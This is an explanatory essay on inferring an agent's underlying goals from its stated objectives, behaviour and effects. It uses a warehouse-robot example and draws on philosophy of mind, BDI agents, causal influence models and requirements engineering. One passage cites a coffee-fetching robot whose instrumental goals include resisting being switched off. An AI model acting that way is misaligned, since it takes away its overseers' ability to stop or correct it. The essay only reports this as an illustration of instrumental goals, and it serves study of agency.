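# Inferring an agent's underlying goals from its stated objectives and observed effects

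## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Goal inference means trying to work out an agent's goals from evidence about it. People do this every day, often without noticing. A driver sees someone glance up the road from the kerb and concludes that she wants to cross. A court considers what a defendant did and decides what he intended. Engineers now face the same task with machines, where the evidence often consists of a written list of the agent's objectives and a record of its actions' effects.

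A *stated objective* is anything that the agent or its designer explicitly identifies as wanted, such as an instruction, a scoring rule in a program or the agent's own account of itself. The investigator looks for a *higher-level goal*, an outcome that would explain the agent's stated objectives because achieving them helps bring it about.

For example, a robot that moves pallets around a warehouse might have the stated objectives of keeping aisle A clear, keeping its battery above 40%, and finishing its round by 18:00. After some months, the staff notice that the trucks leave on time, the floor is wearing down, and the night guard has less to do. Nobody has written down why the robot has these objectives and no others, so the goal behind them must be inferred. The obvious guess is punctual deliveries, but it could be wrong, and it is not yet clear whose goal that would be.

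### Agents, beliefs and desires

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an *agent* as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%. If the odds were swapped and the mouse learned this, it would choose left instead, so it counts as an agent.

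People normally explain what an agent does by citing a belief and a desire together. A *belief*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case, for instance that a coffee mug is on the desk. A *desire* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from its usual signs. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant and keep thinking about it. On the most widely held theory, acting to get the thing is the essential sign, and to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Neither state produces much behaviour alone. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help.

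An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its instrumental goals are to acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it is done. A goal can be both final and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

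A listed objective can also be an instance of a broader goal rather than a means to it. A person who wants to be civil may hold back from shouting at a drunk in the street, and holding back is itself civil behaviour. The encyclopedia calls the desire to hold back a realizer desire. Similarly, keeping aisle A clear could be a means to quick loading, or it could be part of what someone understands by a tidy warehouse.

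### Policies, rewards and causal diagrams

Computer scientists express the same ideas mathematically with the *Markov decision process*, their standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. In the robot's case, a state describes its position, its battery level, what is lying in aisle A and the time, and the actions are things like driving forward, lifting and going to charge. Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

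A *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number to each state or action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A *policy* π is the rule that says what the agent does in each situation: "if the battery is at 42% and the charger is free, charge". Modellers usually assume that the agent follows the policy with the highest expected total,

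E_π [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

More than one reward function fits the three lines of the warehouse robot's list. One might give a point for every minute that aisle A is clear, subtract five for every minute that the battery is under 40%, and add fifty for finishing by 18:00. Another might give a much larger bonus for finishing on time, in which case the best policy might be to let the aisle fill up in the last half hour.

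A reward function also does not show which event leads to which. Ward and colleagues represent this with a *causal influence model*, a diagram with equations. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance variables and diamonds for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Arrows run from causes to effects, except that an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The agent's policy determines its decision, and an equation determines each other variable from the variables that point to it and some random noise. In the mouse's diagram, its choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. In the warehouse diagram, an arrow runs from the robot's route to the state of the floor. An investigator wants to find out whether any path continues from the floor to the robot's utility.

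Such a diagram can depict the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues regard the agent's view as the standard reading when asking what an agent intends, since intentions depend on beliefs. They find a diagram of the actual world more useful to an observer whose only evidence is the agent's behaviour in that world.

### What the agent says, does and causes

An investigator can infer an agent's goals from what it says it wants, what it does, and what its actions cause. These kinds of evidence are useful for quite different purposes.

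The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls a person's unforced word the very best evidence of what that person desires, but shows that it misleads because people state their desires more specifically than they hold them. A customer who orders baked beans has no number of beans in mind and would be at a loss if the waiter asked for one. Yet people often answer questions of this kind, and afterwards the answer looks like part of what they wanted. The robot's 40% may be a similar case. Probably nobody cares about 40 as opposed to 38; perhaps a settings page required a figure and someone supplied one. A stated objective is decent evidence that something close to it matters, but poorer evidence of exactly what. A machine's statements about itself may also have little to do with what drives it.

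Inferring goals from behaviour avoids some of these problems, but the same action can fit many desires, depending on what the observer assumes the agent believes. If the robot always takes the long way round aisle A, it may be keeping the aisle free for others, or its map may wrongly show the aisle as blocked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who knows the agent's goals can work back from its actions to its beliefs, but with AI systems both goals and beliefs are frequently uncertain, and many combinations of the two then fit the same actions.

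An agent's *effects* are the states of the world that would have been different had the agent acted otherwise. If the haulage firm hired a better dispatcher in the month the robot arrived, the punctual trucks may not be an effect of the robot. Anything that moves about in a building for months will cause thousands of effects, nearly all of no interest to anyone. An *intended effect* is one that is part of the reason the agent chose its action, and a *side effect* is one that is not. An investigator cannot tell which of the two an effect is just by observing that it occurred, but can test for this by asking, in essence, whether the agent would still have taken the action had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

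### Whose goal?

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish what the agent's designer wanted, what the agent pursues, and what the agent's activity in fact promotes. These can differ greatly, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is excellent at reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it pursues nothing. If it rolled there by accident, it has no designer either.

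Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching it as before, and the room will get colder and colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by the definition above. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, however, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward, because the policy is frozen once training ends and only retraining would adapt it. They conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That seems right for thermostats, but less obviously so for a system that can read about a change in its surroundings and adjust on the spot, as current language models can to some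 extent.

How to interpret the warehouse robot's list depends on where it came from. If a manager typed it in, the list is primarily evidence about the manager, and the robot may pursue only those three objectives. If the manager gave the robot one broad instruction and its planning software produced the three objectives as steps, the list is evidence about what the robot is pursuing. The worn floor shows what the robot's activity promotes, but concluding that anyone wants that effect would require a separate argument.

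### What makes an answer correct

Even if the question is definitely about the robot, philosophers disagree about what it is for the robot to have a goal, and so about what would make an inferred goal correct.

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means working from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will do what it was built for, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or a battery. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably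 and extensively really does have beliefs and desires, with no further requirement. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a later summary of his view, adds "whatever its innards".

An obvious objection to inferring goals from behavior is that it would attribute goals to everything. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that interpreting the lectern this way doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, because people already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to fit.

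A second objection to Dennett's account is that it makes a system's goals depend on who is interpreting it. His early paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage that reading, and argued that although adopting the intentional stance is optional, whether it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's criterion too dependent on the interpreter, and asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent.

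The rival view holds that a goal is a state inside the agent that causes its behaviour. In the best-known form of this view, representationalism, the agent has an inner representation of what it believes or wants, and this representation has to play the right part in producing what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this picture for beliefs. A thought experiment challenges it by imagining an alien called Rudolfo who lands, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he has beliefs about tax deadlines, though nobody has any idea what is going on in his head.

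The inner-state view is strongest when predictions must cover situations unlike any yet observed. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah granted that the stance explains the human concept of agency. But he objected that a goal's fit with all the behaviour so far gives no reason to expect it to fit in very different circumstances, and that this expectation needs other support, such as knowledge of the mechanism. jbkjr replied that we can also require an intentional model to predict well in new situations, and conceded that building such a model means mirroring the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. Shah agreed. So the two views may be closer in practice than in theory. Dennett thought that some version of the inner-representation hypothesis would probably prove true of human brains,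 and objected only to treating it as inevitable.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, takes a position in between. He accepts a goal as genuine only if it unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites. A thermostat does not want 68 degrees, because a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 explains everything it does. Similarly, a chameleon catching a fly is not pursuing a meal if its tongue turns out to work by one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement. An animal that gets food by digging, climbing, swimming and keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells, passes the test. On this view, examining an agent's inner mechanism can refute a claim about its goals, but the claim can be true without a matching inner representation.

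These views differ on when the statement "the robot wants the trucks to leave on time" is correct. For Dennett, it is correct if it belongs to the interpretation that best predicts what the robot does. For example, it might correctly predict that the robot will hurry when a departure moves to 17:00, while the three written objectives do not. If another goal predicts equally well, there may be no fact about which one the robot has. On the inner-state view, the statement is correct only if something in the robot represents the trucks' departure and steers what the robot does. Of two goals that predict the same behaviour, the robot may then have only one, and inspecting the machine could show which. If the software contains three fixed rules and nothing about trucks, the statement is false of the robot on this view, and also on Bennett's if the rules amount to one mechanism. It may still be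 true of whoever wrote the rules.

The investigator can work in the same order whichever view they take. They first list candidate goals, then check each one for consistency (are the goal, the stated objectives and the known facts compatible?) and sufficiency (does the goal, with the agent's beliefs, account for every stated objective?). Next, they separate intended effects from side effects. They then infer goals from the agent's behaviour. The main formal tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from what an agent does. Usually more than one candidate survives, so the investigator has to establish what remains open and what further evidence would settle it. Finally, they reread the written objectives as evidence of what their author wanted.

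## Listing the higher-level goals that could explain stated objectives

To list candidate goals, an investigator takes each stated objective, asks why anyone would want it, and writes down every outcome that it would help bring about. Outcomes that turn up under several objectives become candidates. In the warehouse, suppose that aisle A leads to the loading dock and that the trucks leave at 18:30. The answers might then look like this:

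| Stated objective | Outcomes it would help bring about |
|---|---|
| Keep aisle A clear | Pallets reach the dock quickly; people can get out in a fire; the night guard has a clear path |
| Keep the battery above 40% | The robot never stalls during a round; the battery lasts for more years |
| Finish the round by 18:00 | The pallets are on the dock before the trucks leave; nothing moves in the building at night; the robot charges on cheap evening electricity |

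Getting the pallets to the dock in time appears in two rows, and a stalled robot would make them late, so all three objectives fit under one goal:

- The trucks leave on time
  - The pallets reach the dock before 18:30
    - Keep aisle A clear
    - Finish the round by 18:00
  - The robot does not stall during a round
    - Keep the battery above 40%

The same table supports a second tree, whose top-level goal is an easy shift for the night guard. A clear aisle gives him an unobstructed path, an early finish leaves nothing moving in the building, and a charged robot doesn't get stranded across a doorway. The last link is a bit strained, but strained candidates stay on the list for now because the next step is to test them.

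The effects the staff noticed can suggest possible goals. Few people would think of the second tree if nobody had mentioned that the guard has less to do. The worn floor appears in neither tree, and it is hard to think of a goal it would serve.

### From an end to its means, and back

Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, describe the downward step, in which one desire produces another. For example, a traveller with a standing desire to brush her teeth at bedtime unpacks in a hotel and finds that she forgot her toothpaste. By their rule, someone who wants to perform an action also wants whatever resources it requires, with the same priority, so she wants toothpaste. She has no idea where to buy it, so she also wants to know where a drugstore is. That is why she recognises her chance when she later happens to pass one, and goes in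 to buy some.

Such a derived desire is linked to its source desire in three ways. The agent cannot satisfy the source desire without satisfying the derived one, at least on its current plan. Anything that outranks the source desire also outranks the derived one. If the source desire ends, the derived one ends too.

An investigator can also use these ties to check a proposed link. If aisle A matters only because the trucks must leave on time, it should stop mattering on a public holiday when no trucks leave. If the robot will delay the trucks to avoid bumping into someone, but will not block aisle A even to avoid that, the aisle must matter for some other reason as well. The holiday test works best on an agent that generates its own objectives, since a rule typed in by a manager may stay in force on holidays only because he forgot to switch it off.

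The battery objective is much less useful for choosing between trees. The robot needs charge for everything it does, so the rule derives "keep the battery charged" from practically any goal that involves driving.

Wassel and Thomason also argue against writing such a desire as a threshold. A robot with a rule to recharge below 50% has no reason to recharge at 90%, even if it is idle and right beside a charger. They would treat any charge below 100% as a reason to recharge, with a priority that rises as the battery empties. If the warehouse robot tops up at 90% whenever it has nothing else to do, the 40% threshold on its list only roughly describes its goal.

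### Goal trees in belief-desire-intention agents

Some software agents, such as *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, have a built-in goal tree. They run on explicit beliefs, goals and plans that their programmers wrote. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents these as a *goal-plan tree*, with actions at the bottom and goals above them. Some goals require the agent to carry out all the branches below them, and others require it to choose one.

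His example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has free, low-quality coffee, but the agent needs a staff card to get it. A colleague, Ann, has decent free coffee in her office, if she is in. The shop sells good but expensive coffee.

Winikoff's method explains an action by the goals it served, which are above it in the tree, the beliefs that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the preferences that decided between the remaining options. Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has money. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

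This answer omits the goal of getting coffee because Winikoff leaves out any goal that offers a choice of branches, since "I want to get coffee" is less informative than naming the kind of coffee. That makes sense in a short explanation, but an investigator listing goals should keep the more general one. Knowing that the agent wants coffee, and not just kitchen coffee, lets the investigator predict that it will walk to the shop when the kitchen is closed.

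People who ask "why?" often have a particular alternative in mind. If they ask why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer is only that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The answer omits the higher-level goals that both options share, because either card would have served them. If they ask why it fetched the card instead of setting off for the shop, the answer under the same rules again includes the goal of getting coffee from the kitchen.

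An investigator can therefore target a particular level of the tree by choosing which alternative to ask about. "Why 18:00 rather than 17:55?" will probably get an answer about round numbers, while "Why 18:00 rather than midnight?" should get one about trucks.

When Winikoff tested such explanations on people, he found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones, but no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than none. So a complete tree may be useful to an investigator but a poor explanation to give the warehouse staff.

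The programmer of a BDI agent specifies the links in the tree, but an outside investigator has to guess them and should note a reason for each. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for these notes. In it, a plan addresses a goal, an intention fulfils a desire, and a belief motivates a desire. Any of these can have a justification, which is the evidence or rationale behind it.

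They also tested whether the scheme helped the language model GPT-4o spot contradictions. In two of nine tests, the model caught something it had otherwise missed. One of these catches was that nobody can buy water filters while at work, which is disputable because someone could order them by phone. A labelled link can still be wrong, though the label makes the error easier to find.

### Ranked goals, and goals taken over from others

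Sometimes an agent has an objective simply because someone requested it. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) models this in the situation calculus, a logic that represents each situation by the sequence of actions that led to it.

In this model an agent's goals have ranks, with 0 the highest, and each goal picks out the possible futures that satisfy it. Let Fₙ be the futures that satisfy the goal at rank n and that the agent considers possible. The agent's intentions then come from narrowing down the futures rank by rank:

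I₀ = F₀

Iₙ = Fₙ ∩ Iₙ₋₁ if at least one future is in both sets, and otherwise Iₙ = Iₙ₋₁

In words, the agent takes its goals in order of importance and skips any it cannot combine with the more important ones. (If even the top goal is impossible, I₀ contains every future the agent considers possible.) The agent intends whatever holds in all the remaining futures.

In Khan's example, a rescue drone's first goal is to reach its destination, and its second is to pass through a certain waypoint on the way. After take-off, a controller tells the drone that there is a thunderstorm at that waypoint and asks it to visit a different one. Khan assumes for simplicity that a requested goal always enters at rank 0 and pushes the others down by one. The drone now intends to visit the new waypoint. It no longer intends to visit the old one, because it cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm,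 but the old goal stays in the ranking. An investigator who lists only an agent's current intentions will miss goals like this one, which might matter again once the storm has passed.

The immediate cause of the drone's arrival at the new waypoint is that it flew there, but knowing this doesn't explain why it went. Under Khan's definition, an explanation therefore includes the intention behind the flight and whatever caused that intention, in this case the controller's request. The same analysis can extend to the controller, who may have made the request because of an earlier commitment to safety.

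The hardest part is recognising the intention behind an action, which the method leaves to a separate module that Khan treats as a black box. The method is useful in listing goals as a reminder to record where each objective came from. If the warehouse manager typed in "finish by 18:00", the next "why?" is about the manager, and the tree should show the change of person at that point.

### Linking a detailed description to an abstract one

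"The dock is ready" is a convenient name for an outcome, but people may disagree about what it requires. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) give a precise way to connect abstract descriptions with detailed ones. They start with a high-level and a low-level theory of the same agent. Each theory specifies what is true at the start, when each action is possible, and what each action changes. A *refinement mapping* translates every high-level action into a small program of low-level actions, and every high-level fact into a low-level condition.

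In the example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level theory has only two kinds of action, taking a route and delivering. The low-level theory includes individual roads, road closures, unloading and signatures. The mapping translates "deliver" as "unload, then get a signature", and "this is a priority shipment" as "the weather is bad or the shipment is express".

The two main definitions compare the *models* of the theories, the complete scenarios consistent with each theory. A high-level model matches a low-level one if they agree on every high-level fact and on which high-level actions are possible, both at the start and after any series of such actions.

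- The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every low-level model has a matching high-level model. This guarantees that if the high-level theory implies that a plan will work, some detailed version of the plan will work too.
- It is a *complete abstraction* if every high-level model has a matching low-level model. This guarantees the converse: if the low-level theory implies that some detailed version of a plan will work, the high-level theory implies that the plan will work.

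The abstraction in the café example is sound but not complete. The high-level theory does not specify whether the shipment has priority, so it allows delivery by route B, which is closed to priority shipments. The low-level theory rules out route B because it includes the fact that the shipment is express. The abstraction becomes complete once the high-level theory includes the shipment's priority and a full list of which routes connect which places.

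To verify soundness, one checks that the low-level theory implies the translated starting facts. It must also imply that each high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run, and that running the program changes the translated facts as the high-level theory describes.

In a sound abstraction, every way of carrying out a high-level action has the same high-level result, so the investigator can quickly check a proposed tree by looking for actions whose high-level results vary. Suppose the investigator defines "the dock is ready" as "all pallets are on the dock and aisle A is clear". If the robot can finish its round by one path that leaves the aisle clear and another that leaves it blocked, "finish the round" is too coarse an action for this description, and the investigator should split it in two.

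Soundness depends on what the agent can do and bring about, not on what it wants. The same robot could have one sound abstraction in terms of truck punctuality and another in terms of floor wear. A mapping therefore makes a candidate goal precise enough to test, but is not a reason to prefer that goal over another.

### One goal for several agents

The goal at the top of a tree may not belong to any single part of the system. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group of agents can be modelled as one agent with one utility function. Their test case is the *actor-critic* design, common in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions to maximise the reward the critic predicts, and the critic adjusts its predictions to make them accurate. Neither maximises the reward itself, but together they seem to. Kenton and colleagues had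 earlier suggested drawing the pair as a single agent, but gave no argument for it.

Jørgensen and colleagues supply one, using causal influence models extended to several agents. They compare two ways to predict what happens after some change y, such as a change in one member's preferences. One is to make the change in the detailed model M, let the members respond, and translate the outcome into high-level terms. The other is to translate the change first and let the high-level model M* respond. M* is a valid abstraction if the two always agree:

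P(τ(V) | M, y) = P(V* | M*, ω(y))

Here V and V* are the variables of the two models, τ translates their values, and ω translates the change. The group counts as one agent if its decision in M* is the best response to a single utility function in every circumstance the model allows. They prove that the actor-critic pair meets this condition, with the reward as its utility function.

One simulation had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. The test was to change the citizens' preferences and predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. The baseline predicted no change. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others, the single-agent model had 95.0% less error than the baseline. It had 88.6% less error when the median vote won, and 9.3% more when a randomly chosen citizen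 decided for the whole country.

So asking what a country wants makes much more sense under some ways of making decisions than under others. The size of the difference depends partly on the simulation's set-up, which gave every country a utility function of the same form and assumed that the citizens' new preferences changed only one part of it. Jørgensen and colleagues know that this is true for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, but not whether it is true for the other two methods.

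One of their results helps rule out candidate goals. If none of the parts would ever change how it works in response to changes elsewhere, then the whole is not an agent in any interesting sense either, provided that the high-level description keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. If the warehouse robot, the dock doors and the lights all run on fixed rules, an investigator should not put a goal for the whole building at the top of the tree unless it is attributed to whoever set the rules.

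### From a brain to its values

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes a way to infer what a person believes and values from the physical workings of their brain. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Nobody will ever have these, so the proposal defines what a correct answer would be and leaves open how to find one in practice.

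The procedure ascribes a *decision algorithm* to the brain, a description in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of neurons. Ku uses four criteria to choose among the possible algorithms. The algorithm's steps should correspond to those of the brain's causal processes (isomorphism). It should compress the brain's behaviour into a short description (parsimony). The beliefs it ascribes should be coherent. It should also portray the person as instrumentally rational, taking sensible means to her ends. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku calls the last two criteria "charity".

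Each criterion limits the others. If charity were the only criterion, we would interpret everyone as perfectly rational with very odd desires. A description that matched every neuron would not compress anything. Ku takes the focus on rational interpretation from Dennett's intentional stance, but also requires the interpretation to match the brain's inner workings.

A commenter on the talk objected that a brain does not contain enough information to determine what its owner wants. For example, a thermostat's switch may be wired to a heater or an air conditioner, and nobody can tell what temperature it is aiming for without knowing which. Ku replied that the simplest systems have goals only about their own sensory states, but a more complex system can have goals about the outside world if the best explanation of its reasoning involves thoughts about what causes those states. The commenter then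 asked who the explanation would be best for, since someone who could predict every particle in the brain would have no use for beliefs and desires. This seems a fair point about levels of description in general, because how good an abstract description is depends on the observer's limits and interests.

Ku also wants to go one level higher, to the standards people use to decide what to value. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* counts a change in someone's values as a distortion unless it comes from satisfying such standards. A change through mere habit would be a distortion, but a smoker coming to want cigarettes less because she thinks she ought to would not. The warehouse robot probably has no such standards, though its manager does.

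### Choosing the level

An investigator can always add a higher-level goal above the last one, but has to stop at some point. For example, the aisle is kept clear so that the pallets arrive, so that the trucks leave on time, so that customers are satisfied, so that the firm makes money, so that the owners do well.

A goal that is too low restates the objective, as in "the robot keeps aisle A clear because it wants aisle A unobstructed". Formal tests do not catch this. In the framework of Banihashemi and colleagues, a high-level theory can copy every low-level fact and action and still be sound and complete. One sign of the mistake is a tree with as many goals at the top as objectives at the bottom. Another is that every new objective comes as a surprise. If the trucks move to a dock at the end of aisle B, an investigator who settled on "keep aisle A clear" has no reason to expect the robot's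 list to change.

A goal that is too high-level, such as "do well", rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Anything counts as an agent that maximises this function, so assuming that a system has it produces no substantive predictions and therefore no false ones.

The simplest way to detect a goal that is too general is to replace a stated objective with its opposite and see whether the goal still explains it. Suppose a robot's stated objective is to keep aisle A clear. The goal "do well" would explain keeping the aisle blocked just as easily, given suitable beliefs about what doing well involves, whereas "the trucks leave on time" would explain it only if the robot held the unlikely belief that blocking the aisle helps the trucks leave on time. In general, the higher the goal, the more the explanation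 depends on beliefs the investigator has assumed.

More than one level of goal usually remains plausible, and which is best depends on what the investigator wants to predict. "The pallets reach the dock before 18:30" is enough to predict tomorrow's round. Predicting what happens if the firm starts sending its goods by rail requires a higher-level goal, perhaps one that belongs to the manager. It helps to list the whole chain, note what each goal predicts that the one below it does not, and then drop any higher-level goal that adds no predictions.

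## Testing a candidate goal for consistency and sufficiency

A goal becomes a candidate whenever the stated objectives might help bring it about, so many candidates will be wrong. To test one, an investigator writes down the stated objectives (D), the background facts and the agent's beliefs (B), and the candidate goal (G). No standard definition covers everything G must do to explain D, so the five conditions below come partly from software engineering and partly from philosophy.

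- Achievement: meeting all the objectives brings about the goal. In symbols, D ∪ B ⊨ G, where ⊨ means "guarantees".
- Sufficiency: the goal and the background together give the agent a reason for every objective in D.
- Consistency: the objectives, the background and the goal do not contradict one another. In symbols, D ∪ B ∪ {G} ⊭ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction.
- Minimality: no objective is idle. Without any one objective d, the others no longer guarantee the goal: (D \ {d}) ∪ B ⊭ G.
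- The causal condition: the agent has each objective because of its effect on the goal.

It is tempting to define sufficiency as the reverse of achievement, so that G and B guarantee each objective. That would be too strict. Someone who wants the trucks to leave on time doesn't have to keep aisle A clear, because she could widen aisle B instead. A more reasonable version asks only that, as far as the agent believes, each objective makes the goal more likely:

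P(G | d, B) > P(G | not d, B)

These probabilities should describe what would happen if someone made d true or false. A dispatcher's cheerfulness may be a good sign that the trucks will leave on time, but cheering him up won't make them leave sooner.

A goal can be sufficient to explain an agent's objectives even if meeting them doesn't achieve the goal. A student has a good reason to revise for an exam even though revising doesn't guarantee a pass. The agent may also have false beliefs. Suppose the trucks now leave at 17:30 and the warehouse manager hasn't heard. Meeting the objectives on his list no longer gets the trucks away on time, but the goal of punctual trucks still explains why he wrote the list. The investigator should therefore judge sufficiency by the agent's beliefs, and can check achievement separately against those beliefs and against the facts.

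### Goal refinement

Achievement, consistency and minimality come from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what software should do before building it. In *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, Letier and van Lamsweerde describe goals as statements of intent, ranging from broad strategic concerns to technical requirements on the software and assumptions about its surroundings. Engineers *refine* a high-level goal by finding a set of more specific goals that together secure it. In *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) require the specific goals to guarantee the general one, to be consistent with what is known about the domain, and to include nothing superfluous.

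They also give patterns for refinements that engineers can prove correct once and then reuse. One pattern uses a milestone, R. To secure "whenever P happens, Q eventually follows", it is enough to secure both "whenever P happens, R eventually follows" and "whenever R happens, Q eventually follows". For example, an emergency service could split "an ambulance reaches every caller" into "the control room sends an ambulance to every caller" and "every ambulance sent arrives".

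An investigator works in the other direction, from the specific goals to the general one, and looks for missing steps. The warehouse robot's objectives cover moving pallets to the dock but not loading them onto the trucks. Either someone else loads them, or keeping the trucks on time is not the goal.

Engineers know the goal and can add whatever requirements it needs, but the investigator has to take the agent's list as it is. That list may be incomplete or contain leftovers from an earlier purpose, so a failed condition is a reason to look further and doesn't always refute the candidate.

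### The warehouse robot

Let G be "the trucks leave on time", meaning that they leave by 18:30 with all of that day's pallets on board. The robot's objectives are to keep aisle A clear, keep the battery above 40% and finish the round by 18:00. Suppose the investigator has learned that the robot's round brings all of the day's pallets to the dock, that human loaders then need 25 minutes to load them onto the trucks, and that the loaders can reach the dock only through aisle A.

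Achievement holds because the loaders are done by 18:25 if the robot finishes by 18:00 and the aisle is clear. Consistency also holds because nothing here is contradictory.

The battery objective fails two of the tests. It is idle, because a robot that has finished its round by 18:00 evidently had enough charge. It also lacks a reason, because none of the three facts suggests that the trucks are more likely to be late when the battery is at 39% than at 41%.

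Now suppose the investigator learns from the robot's manual that it drives at half speed below 40% charge to protect the battery. A low charge makes a late finish more likely, so the goal now explains the battery objective, including the figure of 40. But the objective is still idle, because the 18:00 deadline already covers everything the charge was needed for. This happens because the three objectives don't belong on the same level. Refinement conditions apply to one goal and the subgoals directly beneath it, and the battery objective belongs beneath "finish the round by 18:00". The test therefore shows that the earlier goal tree was wrong to put it on a separate branch.

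Idle objectives aren't necessarily mistakes. People often add a second safeguard in case the first fails, and because nothing is guaranteed, almost any precaution slightly raises the chance of success.

It matters that the fact about half speed came from the manual, because an investigator who is allowed to invent facts can make any goal explain any objective. Even so, the fact does little to favour the goal of punctual trucks over other candidates, since a robot driving at half speed would also be in the night guard's way for longer.

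Suppose the manager then adds a fourth objective, to hold every parcel in the building for 24 hours. The trucks have to leave with pallets that arrived the same morning, so the robot cannot meet this objective while the trucks leave on time, and the candidate goal fails the consistency test.

This failure also makes the achievement test useless. The first three objectives already guaranteed G, and the fourth rules G out, so the list now contradicts the known facts even without G added. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so the four objectives "guarantee" both that the trucks leave on time and that they leave late. It is therefore best to check consistency first.

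The conflict has several possible explanations. One of the facts may be wrong. If the trucks carry the previous day's pallets, for example, all four objectives are compatible. The fourth objective may come from someone else, such as a customs office, and serve a different purpose. The manager may not have noticed the conflict, or may know about it and expect the robot to prioritize one objective, as Khan's drone does with its ranked goals. Or the investigator may have been wrong to guess that the goal is punctual trucks. The goal "Inspectors can examine every parcel before it leaves" would explain the 24 hours, the clear aisle and, if the inspectors come at 18:00, the deadline.

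### Having an objective because of its effect

A goal can pass the first four tests by coincidence. For example, the manager's list may reliably make the night guard's shift easier even though the manager never thought about the guard. The causal condition is meant to exclude such cases, and three philosophers have worked on versions of it.

Larry Wright argues in *Teleological Explanations* (1976) that an agent does something for the sake of a goal G if doing it tends to bring about G and the agent does it *because* it tends to bring about G. The 18:00 deadline is for the sake of the trucks if finishing by then helps them leave on time and this is why the deadline is on the list. In that case, there would have been no such deadline if the finishing time had made no difference to the trucks.

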